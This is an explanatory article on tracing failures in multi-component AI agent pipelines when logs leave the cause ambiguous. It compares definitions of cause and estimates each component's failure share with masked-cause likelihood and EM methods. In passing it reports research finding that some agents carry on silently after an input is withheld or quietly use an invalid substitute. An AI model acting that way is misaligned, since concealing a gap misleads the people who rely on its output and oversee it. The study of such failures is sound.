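# Attributing failures in AI agent pipelines when the logs only narrow down the cause

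## How agent pipelines fail and what their logs show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Developers usually assemble an agent from parts with different jobs. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), divides an agent's abilities into reasoning, memory, planning and tool use. When the agent fails, its developers want to know which part to repair, but the log often only narrows the cause to two or three parts. Reliability engineers and biostatisticians have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name "masked cause of failure".

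A *component* is a part of the agent system that can be at fault on its own, even if it isn't a separate model. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the planning, orchestration and tool-use modules of a single agent as components because each makes its own decisions. Many agents have a planner, a retrieval step that looks up documents, tool calls (requests from the agent to other software) and a monitor that checks what the agent is about to do.

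### An error that surfaces somewhere else

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle returns. A customer writes that she bought a jacket on sale 40 days ago and asks for a refund. The shop takes back sale items for 30 days and everything else for 60. The planner breaks the request into steps and writes a search query for the shop's rules. Retrieval runs the query and returns the top-ranked passage. A tool call fetches the purchase date from the order database. Ordinary code then compares the date with the limit. If the order is recent enough, a second tool call pays the refund unless the monitor blocks it.

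Now suppose the planner's query mentions jackets but leaves out the sale. Retrieval returns the 60-day rule, which is correct for that query. The database supplies the right date, and 40 days is less than 60, so the refund seems to fall within the limit. The monitor passes it, and the shop pays money it did not owe. The mistake arose in the planner, but nobody could see it until the tool call issued the refund.

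An ordinary program often stops with an error message where something breaks. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can fail silently, and one bad early step may show its effects only at the end. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) documents how this happened when experimenters withheld an input from agents. Some agents carried on without mentioning the missing input, while others acknowledged it and then used an invalid substitute. Later steps could then compute correctly from a wrong result, so a reader who checked those steps one at a time would have found no error.

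*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often errors surface away from their source. The study covers ten agents built on Dify and Coze, platforms on which users connect ready-made blocks, or nodes, with little programming. The agents wrote and repaired code, planned trips, answered product questions and did research. The researchers collected 293 failures from 1,387 test inputs and added 14 that users had reported. Three annotators then looked in each of the 307 logs for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

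In 32% of the failures, the decisive error occurred in a different node from the one where the failure appeared. In more than 10% of cases, the two nodes were separated by more than 40% of the workflow's length. In the travel planner, for example, a user received an itinerary that broke the time limits in the request, and had to trace back through seven dependencies between nodes to find that the planning agent had overlooked travel time when it divided up the task.

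The distance also varied with the kind of node at fault. About 40% of the errors that began in language-model and agent nodes surfaced in a different node, as did 45% of those that began in the nodes that control branching and looping. An engineer who always blamed the node where the error appeared would be wrong about a third of the time, and more often when the fault lay in planning or control.

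The 32% figure counts displacement between nodes, which are smaller than components, so an error that travels from one language-model node to the next counts as displaced even if both nodes belong to the planner. The labels also depend on the annotators' judgement of what a correction would have done. The sample leans towards software work, since a single program-repair agent contributed 62 of the 307 failures. Still, if the displacement rate is anywhere near a third, an investigator can't assume that a failure's cause is where its symptom appears.

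### What a trace records

A *run* is one attempt by the agent system at one task, and a *trace* is the step-by-step log of a run. Huo and colleagues describe an ideal trace that records, for each step, the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action it took and what the environment returned. Traces get long. Agents that fix reported problems in software projects often need more than 40 steps, and the runs in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) typically produced from tens to a few hundred entries each. That paper also calls for diagnostic traces to identify the agent behind each step and include the monitor's decisions, which a log of only model and tool calls would lack.

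Real traces fall short of the ideal, partly by design. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out a common format for recording calls to AI models, retrieval systems and tools. The April 2026 version covers the type of operation, the model's name, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the type of any error. Almost everything an investigator of the jacket refund would want to read is optional and recorded only if the developer turns it on: the messages going into and out of the model, the text of the search query, the documents retrieved, and the arguments and result of a tool call. The stated reasons are sensible: such content is bulky, costs money to store and often contains personal data.

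Even with the options turned on, the logs can still omit some of what the agent saw. For each retrieved document, the format specifies only an identifier and a relevance score. If the shop has edited its returns page since the run, an investigator who looks up the identifier will find a different version from the one the agent saw.

Other logs record what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Chen and colleagues examined Who&When, an earlier benchmark of this kind with 184 failures, and judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from the outputs alone. They had an interest in this result because they were proposing their own benchmark with fuller traces, but their reasoning is easy to check. A component that produces a bad output may have reasoned badly or may have reasoned well from bad material, and a developer needs to see the input to know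 which. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded the full context supplied to each agent at every step, along with the raw logs of its tools, which made automated attribution more accurate.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) makes a related complaint that logs tend to preserve the visible exchange between agents but not which information went into which later step. A chronological list of steps shows that retrieval ran before the refund, but not whether the refund depended on what retrieval returned.

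Finally, customers who rent a model from its maker can see little of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, current in November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the company's recent models return an empty field by default. OpenAI has a similar policy, according to its page *Reasoning models*. Customers can see how many reasoning tokens the model used and request a summary of its reasoning.

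Hidden reasoning matters most when one model fills several roles. If the same model draws up the plan and then writes the tool call, a single response may contain the work of two components. Suppose that response requests a refund on the wrong order. The model may have chosen the wrong order while planning, or chosen the right one and then miscopied its number. The reasoning might have shown which. Even a complete log of visible behaviour has limits here. *Dude, Where's My State?* concludes only that its traces show an agent continuing without visible recovery, and leaves open what the model had internally recognised.

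### From missing records to candidate sets

If the shop uses the default settings, the trace shows that the planner, retrieval and two tool calls ran, how long each took, and that none of them reported an error. The refund was still wrong, and three explanations fit the trace. The planner may have written a poor query. The query may have been fine, but retrieval put the wrong page first. Or both may have worked properly, and the first tool call fetched the date of a different, more recent order.

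A failure's *candidate set* is the set of components that could have caused it, given the evidence. Here it contains the planner (P), retrieval (R) and the tool call (T), written {P,R,T}. If the shop had logged the results of tool calls, an engineer could confirm that the database returned the right order and date, which would rule out the tool call and leave {P,R}. If the shop had also logged search queries, the engineer could check whether the query mentioned the sale, which would leave only one candidate.

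A candidate set with one member is an exact diagnosis. If the set has two or more members, the cause is called a *masked cause*. The size of the set depends on the logging as much as on the fault, so the same bad query can yield {P} with one team's logging and {P,R,T} with another's. Automated diagnosis can also use candidate sets. The system built by Ma and colleagues first narrows each failure to a small set of suspect nodes, then tries to choose among them.

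A set of candidate causes helps only if it contains the true cause. If an engineer mistakenly rules out the tool call that caused a failure, the shorter list is worse than a long one that still includes it. People can also disagree about which cause counts as "the" cause, since either a better query or a better monitor would have stopped the jacket refund.

### One failure or all of them

The customer's bank, the shop's auditor and perhaps a court will ask which component caused this failure. The shop's engineers have a limited budget, so they instead want to know what fraction of all failures each component causes, to see where repairs would do the most good. This fraction is the component's *failure share*.

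Ma and colleagues traced more than half of the failures they studied to language-model and agent nodes. In the three agent systems that Chen and colleagues examined, planners and orchestrators accounted for 18 to 29% of failures. Agents that act on the outside world, for example by browsing the web or editing files, accounted for roughly half. Both groups had experts determine the cause of every failure, then counted the results. This is feasible for a few hundred failures with detailed logs, but not for a company with thousands of failures and default logs.

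Estimating the share of failures each component causes does not require knowing the cause of each failure, just as a pollster can estimate how a city voted without learning how each resident voted. The likelihood methods developed for masked causes estimate these shares from many failures at once. For a single failure, they give at most a probability for each possible cause. An engineer may therefore learn that the planner causes most wrong refunds and still be unable to tell a customer what happened to her order.

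A component's share of failures also depends on how often the other components fail. If the engineers fix the tool calls, the planner's share of the remaining failures goes up, even though the planner works as it did before.

### Two hundred failures

Suppose the shop's agent runs 1,000 times and fails 200 times. If we leave the monitor aside for now, the only possible causes are the planner, retrieval and the tool call. In 40 failures, the plan omits a necessary step, so the planner is identified as the cause. In 20, the search returns nothing despite a sound query, and in another 40, the tool call returns an error that it caused itself. The other 100 failures are masked. For 60 of these, the shop recorded the results of the tool calls, which were correct, but not the queries or the documents. For the other 40, it recorded no content. The table gives the counts and each component's share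 if the masked failures are divided equally among their possible causes.

| Candidate set | Failures | Planner | Retrieval | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {P} | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| {R} | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| {T} | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| {P,R} | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| {P,R,T} | 40 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Total | 200 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |

The simplest way to estimate the shares is to ignore the masked failures and count the 100 exact diagnoses. That gives the planner 40%, retrieval 20% and the tool call 40%. Equal division uses all 200 failures and gives the planner about 42%, retrieval 32% and the tool call 27%. The choice of method changes the repair priorities, because retrieval causes the fewest failures by the first estimate but more than the tool call by the second.

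Counting only exact diagnoses discards evidence. In the 60 failures with the set {P,R}, the engineers know that the tool call was not the cause, but the method ignores this. Tool calls are also over-represented among the failures that are easy to diagnose, because many of their faults produce error messages. If the true cause is always in the candidate set, the tool call can have caused at most 80 of the 200 failures, which are the 40 traced to it exactly and all 40 with three suspects. That is 40%, so the simple count gives the highest share that the data allow.

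Equal division has a different fault. It treats missing information as evidence that the components are equally likely to have caused the failure. It assigns retrieval 30 of the 60 failures in {P,R}, although among the failures that could be traced from the log to just one of those two components, twice as many were traced to the planner as to retrieval. The result also depends on how the engineers divide the agent into components. If they count retrieval as two components, a search engine and a ranking step, each of the 60 failures has three possible causes and retrieval's share rises from 30 to 40, even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

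Any defensible rule for dividing the masked failures among components needs an assumption about how likely a fault in each component is to end up in each candidate set. Dividing them in proportion to the exact diagnoses, two to one in the planner's favour for {P,R}, may well improve the second method, but it could still assign too few to retrieval. The exact diagnoses could favour the planner because a missing step in a plan is easier to spot than a badly ranked document, and the counts in the table are not enough to tell whether this is so.

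## What it means for one component to have caused a failure

A candidate set such as {P,R} is supposed to contain the true cause, which assumes there is one. People who investigate agent failures use "cause" for at least four different points in a run. When these points differ, two investigators can blame different components while agreeing on everything that happened. Some failures also have no single cause under the definition that several benchmarks share.

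### Four definitions

The *first error* is the earliest step at which anything went wrong. It is a poor guide to why a run failed, because agents often make mistakes and then fix them. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

The *origin* is the earliest fault whose consequences lead to the failure, so mistakes that the agent repaired don't count. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. An investigator finds it by tracing the wrong result back through the beliefs and actions that led to it, and doesn't have to determine whether the run would have succeeded without the fault.

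Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the "decisive error" for their benchmark Who&When in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the failure would not have happened but for the mistake. If several mistakes pass the test, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same rule.

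The *point of no return* is the step after which the run can no longer recover. Zhao and colleagues mark the step after which the agent did not recover, without claiming that recovery was impossible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability, at a given step, that this particular agent will still succeed with its remaining steps, and estimates it by restarting the agent from there many times. A more careful agent could have a later point of no return in the same situation.

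In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return at about step 12, and the median first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The window for repair was usually shorter than those medians suggest, because the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return within a single run was one step.

### An outdated page that the planner trusts

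Suppose the shop used to accept sale items for 45 days, and its search index holds both the old returns page and the current one. The planner's query mentions the sale, but retrieval ranks the old page first. The planner applies the old page's limit as written, and since 40 days is less than 45, the agent pays the refund.

The first error, the origin and the decisive error are all in retrieval. If it had returned the current page, the agent would have refused the refund. The planner might also pass the but-for test, because checking the page's date would have prevented the failure. Whether skipping that check was a mistake depends on the planner's job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a similar chain in which a planner chooses an obsolete software interface and a coding agent implements it. Jarmak suspects the planner first, provided that it had been given the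 current interface and no later check was responsible for catching outdated information. If the index supplied stale documentation, the index may be to blame instead. An investigator therefore needs to know what each component was supposed to check, which an event log doesn't show.

Missed chances of this kind are common. In 68 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure occurred, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those cases.

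The point of no return depends on how often the agent checks dates. If it never does, the run is bound to fail once it retrieves the old page. If it sometimes does, the run may be recoverable until the money is sent. If the index held only the old page, nearly every run on this request would be bound to fail from the start. Shen and colleagues call a task "doomed" if the agent succeeds at most one time in eight, and they don't look for a point of failure in such tasks. The but-for test would still identify retrieval.

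### Two errors, each enough to sink the run

Now suppose the planner's query leaves out the sale, so retrieval correctly returns the 60-day rule. Separately, the tool call fetches the date of a different order, placed 10 days ago. The agent compares 10 days with 60 and pays the refund. If the planner had written a good query, the agent would have compared 10 days with 30 and still paid. If the tool call had fetched the right date, the agent would have compared 40 days with 60 and still paid. Correcting either error alone would not have prevented the refund, so neither passes the but-for test, although mistakes clearly caused the refund.

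Philosophers call this overdetermination. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates it with a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If either alone was enough to start the fire, the definition calls the pair the cause and each member only "part of a cause". If both were needed, each is a cause, because the forest would not have burned down without it. The refund is like the first case, so on this account its cause is the bad query together with the wrong date.

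Zhang and colleagues' definition does identify one component because of how it treats the steps around a corrected mistake. The earlier steps stay unchanged, but the later steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Correcting the planner's query therefore also corrects the tool call that follows it, so the run succeeds and the definition attributes the failure to the planner. If the agent had fetched the date before planning the search, the definition would have attributed the failure to the tool call, even though the two mistakes were the same.

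Taken literally, this clause makes the earliest decisive error identical to the first error, because nothing before that error needs correcting and everything after it gets corrected anyway. Zhang and colleagues can't have intended this, since they say that not every mistake leads to failure. But annotators who follow the wording will label some runs differently from those who follow the intention.

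The but-for test also gives the wrong answer when one error causes a failure before another error would have. Suppose the bad query would have led to a refund at step 8, but at step 5 a tool call that should only have looked up the order pays the refund by accident. The refund would have gone out anyway, so under the test the tool call did not cause it. In Halpern's version, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the second rock would have broken it if the first had not. The solution is to record whose rock hit the bottle, which for the shop means logging which call issued the payment.

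Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in the logs of Who&When itself. In 26 of the 58 runs of one agent system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had blocked a call and ended the work. In 25 of these, the software that runs the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark labels the coordinating agent as the cause of 4 of those failures and other agents as the cause of 21. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but the software that produced the answer was not among the components that could be labeled as the cause.

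It is not known how often a failure involves two errors that were each sufficient to cause it. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also reached the failure in 34 of their 95 runs, and in 8 of those the second fault was in the surrounding software. They did not test whether either fault would have been enough alone, so the 34 runs cannot all be counted as overdetermined failures, but the result suggests that investigators should expect some.

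### Small errors that add up

Other failures build up gradually. Suppose a clean run takes 18 steps and the agent may use at most 25. A vague query from the planner adds 4 steps, a badly ranked page adds 5, and a tool call that returns orders a few at a time adds 6. The run now needs 33 steps, so it stops before the customer gets an answer. Correcting any two of the problems would bring the run within the limit, but correcting only one would still leave at least 27 steps, so none of them passes the but-for test. If the limit were 30 steps, correcting any one would be enough, and all three would pass.

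To measure how often agents lose their chance of success gradually, Shen and colleagues tracked an agent's probability of success from step to step in 47 failed runs on programming tasks that it sometimes solved. They called a failure a "cliff" if at least half of the total loss came at one step, and "erosion" otherwise. For example, a fall from 60% to 45%, then to 25%, then to zero is erosion, because the largest drop is 25 of the 60 points. They found 17 cliffs and 30 cases of erosion. A smaller model from the same family had 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion.

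The method compares each action with what the agent would do on average, so a run can show erosion even when one ideal action would have prevented the failure. But if most failures show erosion, an annotator asked for the one step that caused the failure will often give an arbitrary answer.

The table compares the definitions across the three examples, using the 25-step limit for the last one. Its entries for the decisive error are based on the assumption that correcting one error leaves the other, independent errors in place.

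| Definition | Question it answers | Outdated page | Two sufficient errors | Small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | When did anything first go wrong? | Retrieval | Planner | Planner |
| Origin | Where did the trouble that reached the failure begin? | Retrieval | Planner, with the tool call as a second fault | Planner |
| Decisive error | Which single correction would have saved the run? | Retrieval | None | None |
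| Point of no return | When was it too late? | Retrieval, or later if the agent sometimes checks dates | Planner, or later if the agent sometimes rereads the request | Retrieval at the latest |

The decisive error, when it exists, is the most useful of the four for an engineer deciding what to repair. Someone designing an automatic restart would care more about the point of no return.

### How far origins and human labels differ

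Human experts labelled the decisive error in every Who&When run, and Wang and colleagues independently identified the origin in 88 of those runs, so researchers can compare these two definitions on real failures. The decisive error and the origin were the same step in 40 runs. The origin came earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. The two were at most one step apart in 66% of the short runs and 45% of the long ones.

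When the origin came before the labelled step, the plan or the list of known facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. Wang and colleagues expected such gaps because the two definitions answer different questions. That difference explains less than it seems to, because the decisive error is supposed to be the *earliest* mistake whose correction would have saved the run. If correcting the wrong assumption would have saved the run, the human label belonged there too. Otherwise, the origin was not decisive, or one of the two annotations is wrong.

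The 11 runs in which the failure originated after the labelled step are clearer evidence of faulty labels. In most of them, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the run to fail. The experts seem to have marked the first error in those cases.

The origins may be wrong too, because Claude, a language model, annotated them from a written protocol and no human has yet checked a sample for agreement. The study also compares steps rather than components, so the same component may still be at fault when the gap is one or two steps.

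### When experts disagree

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures don't have one correct label. They hired three experts to annotate 289 logs, a collection they call MP-Bench. The experts marked every step they thought helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between experts reached about 60%.

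In one of their examples, an agent can approach a question by searching the web or by writing code. Two analysts may both fully understand the log and still disagree about where the mistake is. One who expects a web search will see the decision to write code as the mistake, while one who accepts either approach will look for it in a later step.

In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a single answer make language models look worse at diagnosis than they are, because a model can be marked wrong for choosing a step that a reasonable expert would also choose. On Who&When, one such benchmark, the best method found the labelled step only 14.2% of the time. For MP-Bench, they instead scored, from 0 to 1, how well each model ranked the steps that the most experts had marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random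 guessing.

The argument is sound in principle, but these numbers don't show how much using a single label lowers scores. MP-Bench uses a different score from Who&When and combines three attempts by each model. Beating random guesses is also a weak standard. A better test would score the same answers twice, once against a single label and once against the labels of all three experts.

Experts can also disagree because they interpret the task differently, so disagreement does not always mean that several answers are right. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guiding perspective, so one expert may have marked only the step that started the problem while another marked every step that passed it on. According to *DCFA* (2026), automated tools also differ in what they look for, with some seeking the decisive error, some the mistakes that set off a cascade, and some every error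 in the log.

A shared definition seems to help annotators agree. In Zhao and colleagues' study, two annotators worked on each failed run, and their agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures may overstate the effect, because both annotators were correcting the same labels drafted by a language model.

Missing information also causes disagreement. Jarmak suggests that when qualified reviewers repeatedly split over the same cases, the log may lack something they need or the rule for assigning causes may be too vague. If the evidence is insufficient, Jarmak recommends recording the cause as unresolved and noting which observation would have settled it. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels. They discussed those until everyone agreed, which can correct misreadings but can't recover inputs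 that weren't logged.

Asking what would settle the argument can show why experts disagree about the cause. If seeing the search query would settle it, they lack a fact. If they agree on every event, and on what each correction would have changed, they are disagreeing about what to call the cause. MP-Bench's figures mix these two kinds of disagreement.

### An unknown cause or no single cause

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives two examples that make the distinction precise. In the first, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which, although examining the rifles would show it. The marksman with that rifle is fully responsible for the death and the other nine are not responsible at all, but given what they know, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

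In the second, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Everyone knows how everyone voted, and changing any single vote would not have changed the result. Chockler and Halpern define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this one became critical. Here k is 5, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6, and further investigation would not change that number.

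Masking models fit the marksmen example because they assume that exactly one component caused each failure and that the log does not show which one. If the shop's log leaves the planner and retrieval equally likely to be the cause, the probability of 1/2 for each reflects missing information, and better logging could change it to 0 or 1. The refund with the bad query and the wrong date is more like the election. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, the planner and the tool call each have a responsibility of 1/2, even with a complete log. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one (the eleven voters' add up to 11/6), so they are not shares of the failure either.

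Reliability engineers could often ignore this problem because the machines they studied stopped when any one part broke, which left little chance for a second part to break in the same failure. An agent usually carries on after an error, so later components can add their own errors.

The choice of definition can therefore change the failure shares even when the logs are perfect. Suppose that in 12 of the shop's 60 failures with the set {P,R}, the query left out the sale and retrieval also served the old returns pages. Correcting only the query would bring up the old 45-day rule for sale items, and correcting only retrieval would bring up the current 60-day rule for everything else, so the shop would still refund the 40-day-old jacket. Blaming the earliest error assigns all 12 failures to the planner, while splitting the blame equally between the two components assigns it 6, which lowers its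 share of all 200 failures by three percentage points.

The shop can avoid an arbitrary choice by treating "planner and retrieval together" as a separate cause. Each failure then has one true cause again, so the engineers can apply a masking model, but they have one more share to estimate from the same 200 failures.

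## Estimating component failure shares from candidate sets

If each failure has one true cause, which may be a combination such as "planner and retrieval together", the shop's engineers can use the candidate sets in their logs as partial evidence about the failure shares. They can then estimate the shares by maximum likelihood, which means finding the shares that make the observed logs most probable.

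The simplest version uses only whether each run passed or failed, which is how graders score most agent tasks. Flehinger, Reiser and Yashchin (1996) analyzed this kind of data in *Inference about defects in the presence of masking*. In the systems they studied, a defect in any component causes a malfunction, and tests then narrow the cause to a subset of the components.

### How a set ends up in the log

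Let p, r and t be the shares of failures caused by the planner, retrieval and the tool call, with p + r + t = 1. A failure caused by the planner can appear in the shop's log as {P}, {P,R} or {P,R,T}, depending on how visible the fault was and what the shop recorded. The masking probability m(PR|P) is the chance that a failure caused by the planner appears as {P,R}, and m(PR|R) is the chance that a failure caused by retrieval does.

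To find how often {P,R} appears overall, multiply each component's failure share by its masking probability and add the results:

Pr({P,R}) = p × m(PR|P) + r × m(PR|R) + t × m(PR|T)

The formulas for the other sets have the same form. Suppose the planner causes half of all failures and retrieval causes a quarter. If 40% of the failures from each appear as {P,R}, and none of the tool call's failures do, then {P,R} should appear in 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 30% of failures, or 60 out of 200.

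The probability of the whole log is the product of one such term for each failure. Statisticians call this product the *likelihood* when they treat the log as fixed and the shares as unknown. Multiplying the terms assumes that the failures are independent. If one outdated page caused 30 runs to fail, engineers would learn much less from those runs than from 30 independent failures.

As it stands, the formula has too many unknowns for the data. Even if the true cause is always in the set and the shop logs only the five sets in its table, there are seven unknowns: two shares (the third follows from them) and five masking probabilities. Only four of the five counts are independent, because they must add up to 200.

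### Three conditions that remove the masking probabilities

Towell (2026), in *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems*, sets out three conditions that together solve this problem.

The first assumption is that the candidate set always contains the true cause. Then m(PR|T) is zero, and the last term of the formula disappears. Towell argues that this assumption is modest because people usually diagnose a fault by ruling out parts that pass a test, so the true cause stays on the list unless a faulty part passes. An agent's faulty tool call can pass if it returns a plausible date for the wrong order. The candidate set would then be {P,R}, and the formula would assign none of those failures to the tool call.

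The second condition is the symmetry assumption: a failure is equally likely to appear as {P,R} whether the planner or retrieval caused it. The two masking probabilities are then the same number, m(PR), and the formula becomes:

Pr({P,R}) = m(PR) × (p + r)

Towell's example is a device with two parts on one circuit board. A test identifies the faulty board, and a closer inspection sometimes identifies the faulty part. If the inspection succeeds equally often for both parts, an unsuccessful inspection gives no information about which part failed. Towell considers this equal success rate the condition most likely to be violated in practice.

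The third condition is that the masking probabilities don't depend on the shares. It usually holds for machines because engineers build the diagnostic equipment before they see the failures. The voltage at which a car reports a fault is fixed at the factory. An agent's developers could break the condition by setting an automated diagnosis tool to name only the planner whenever planner faults are common. The number of {P} entries would then depend on p in two ways, and the formula accounts for only one of them.

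With all three conditions in place, the likelihood of the shop's 200 failures splits into two parts:

[m(P)⁴⁰ × m(R)²⁰ × m(T)⁴⁰ × m(PR)⁶⁰ × m(PRT)⁴⁰] × [p⁴⁰ × r²⁰ × t⁴⁰ × (p + r)⁶⁰ × (p + r + t)⁴⁰]

The first bracket doesn't contain the shares, so its value doesn't affect which p, r and t make the product largest. The engineers can therefore estimate the shares without knowing the masking probabilities. The last factor in the second bracket also has no effect, because p + r + t is 1, so a failure that any component could have caused contributes nothing to the estimate.

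### Solving the shop's example

What remains is p⁴⁰ × r²⁰ × t⁴⁰ × (p + r)⁶⁰. To find its maximum, let g be the combined share of the planner and retrieval, and let q be the planner's part of that. Then p = gq, r = g(1 − q) and t = 1 − g, and the expression becomes:

g¹²⁰ × (1 − g)⁴⁰ × q⁴⁰ × (1 − q)²⁰

xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ is largest when x = a/(a + b), so g = 120/160 = 3/4 and q = 40/60 = 2/3. The planner's share is 50%, and retrieval and the tool call have 25% each.

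One fraction comes from the 160 failures in which the log shows whether the tool call was to blame, and in 120 of those it was not. The other comes from the 60 failures in which the log identifies either the planner or retrieval exactly, and in 40 of those it was the planner. *Exact Maximum Likelihood Estimation Using Masked System Data* (Lin, Usher and Guess, 1993) gives a formula for three-component systems in which only one pair of components can be confused in testing. With the shop's counts, the formula gives the same answer, a ratio of 40:20:20.

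The next table shows how the estimate distributes the 200 failures. Only the totals in the last row come from the log.

| True cause | {P} | {R} | {T} | {P,R} | {P,R,T} | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Retrieval | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Tool call | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 200 |

Under the symmetry assumption, the {P,R} column must hold the same share of the planner's failures as of retrieval's, which is 40% in this table. Because the planner and retrieval appear in the same masked sets, the engineers must also diagnose both exactly at the same rate, here 40%. The rate for the tool call can differ, and is 80%.

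The estimate matches all five counts exactly, but this isn't evidence for the symmetry assumption. The model has four adjustable parameters (two shares and two masking probabilities), and the counts provide four independent values to fit.

Under the same three conditions, the shop's log is about 2,900 times more probable with shares of 50/25/25 than with the 40/20/40 that comes from counting only exact diagnoses. It is only about four times more probable than with the 42/32/27 that comes from dividing masked failures equally. The equal-division estimate therefore remains plausible given these data, but the estimate from exact diagnoses alone does not.

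The estimates are also uncertain because 200 failures are a small sample. The 95% margins of error are roughly ±10 percentage points for the planner, ±9 for retrieval and ±7 for the tool call. These margins cover only sampling error, not any error from a false assumption about masking.

Counting the 800 successful runs gives a failure rate of 20%, so the planner causes a failure in about 10% of all runs, and retrieval and the tool call in about 5% each. The successful runs don't help divide the failures between the components.

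### The probable cause of one failure

The shares also give the probability that each candidate caused a particular masked failure, which Flehinger and colleagues call the *diagnostic probability*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the planner caused a {P,R} failure is the planner's contribution to Pr({P,R}) divided by the total Pr({P,R}). The masking probability cancels, leaving p/(p + r) = 0.5/0.75, or two thirds.

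If the engineers blamed the planner for all 60 of these failures, they could expect to be right about 40 times. For a failure with the set {P,R,T}, the probabilities equal the shares, 50%, 25% and 25%.

The symmetry assumption treats the planner and retrieval alike only in how their faults become candidate sets. One component can still be at fault more often than another, so the assumption is consistent with the answer that the planner is twice as likely as retrieval to be at fault.

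### Reaching the answer by repeated division

The shop's example has a simple solution because its sets are nested, with {P,R} inside {P,R,T}. If the log also contained {R,T}, the substitution with g and q would no longer work. Lin and colleagues showed that the general problem with three components, each failing at a constant rate, reduces to a fourth-degree equation. They tested their method on 30 simulated failures, 10 of them masked, from three components that each had a true failure rate of 1. Their estimates were 0.86, 0.99 and 1.11.

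Larger problems call for the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The engineers can start from equal shares. They divide each masked failure among its suspects in proportion to the current shares, then add up the results to get new shares. They repeat both steps until the shares stop changing.

| Round | {P,R} failures assigned to the planner | Planner | Retrieval | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
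| Start | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 30.0 | 41.7% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 34.1 | 45.4% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 47.3% | 27.6% | 25.1% |
| 7 | 39.5 | 49.7% | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Limit | 40.0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The first round of EM gives the same result as dividing the masked failures equally. The second round divides them again using the shares from the first. The planner's share is now larger than retrieval's, so the planner receives 34 of the 60 {P,R} failures instead of 30.

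The tool call's share converges much sooner than the others. Each round shrinks its distance from its final value by 80%, because only 40 of the 200 failures leave open whether the tool call was to blame. The split between the planner and retrieval gets only about 40% closer to its final value each round, because 90 of the 150 failures assigned to those two components could have come from either one.

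EM generally takes more rounds when more information is missing. *Inference based on the EM algorithm for the competing risks model* (Craiu and Duchesne, 2004) uses a version that also estimates the masking probabilities, so it doesn't need the symmetry assumption. This version usually finished in under 20 rounds when investigators had found the exact cause of some masked failures. Without that information, it took thousands of rounds, and in some cases there was no single answer.

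### Adding the time of failure

Reliability engineers usually know whether a machine failed and when. To use the timing, they describe each component by its *hazard*, the rate at which it causes failures at a given moment among systems still running. If an agent's time is measured in steps, a planner hazard of 0.005 means the planner causes a failure in about 1 of every 200 steps that a run reaches.

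The model treats the agent as a *series system*, which fails as soon as any one component fails. The planner's hazard at time x is hₚ(x), and the probability that it has not caused a failure by then is Sₚ(x), with matching symbols for retrieval (r) and the tool call (t). If the components fail independently, the probability that a run is still going at time x is Sₚ(x) × Sᵣ(x) × Sₜ(x). The term for the planner ending the run at x is that product times hₚ(x), because the run must reach x and the planner must then fail.

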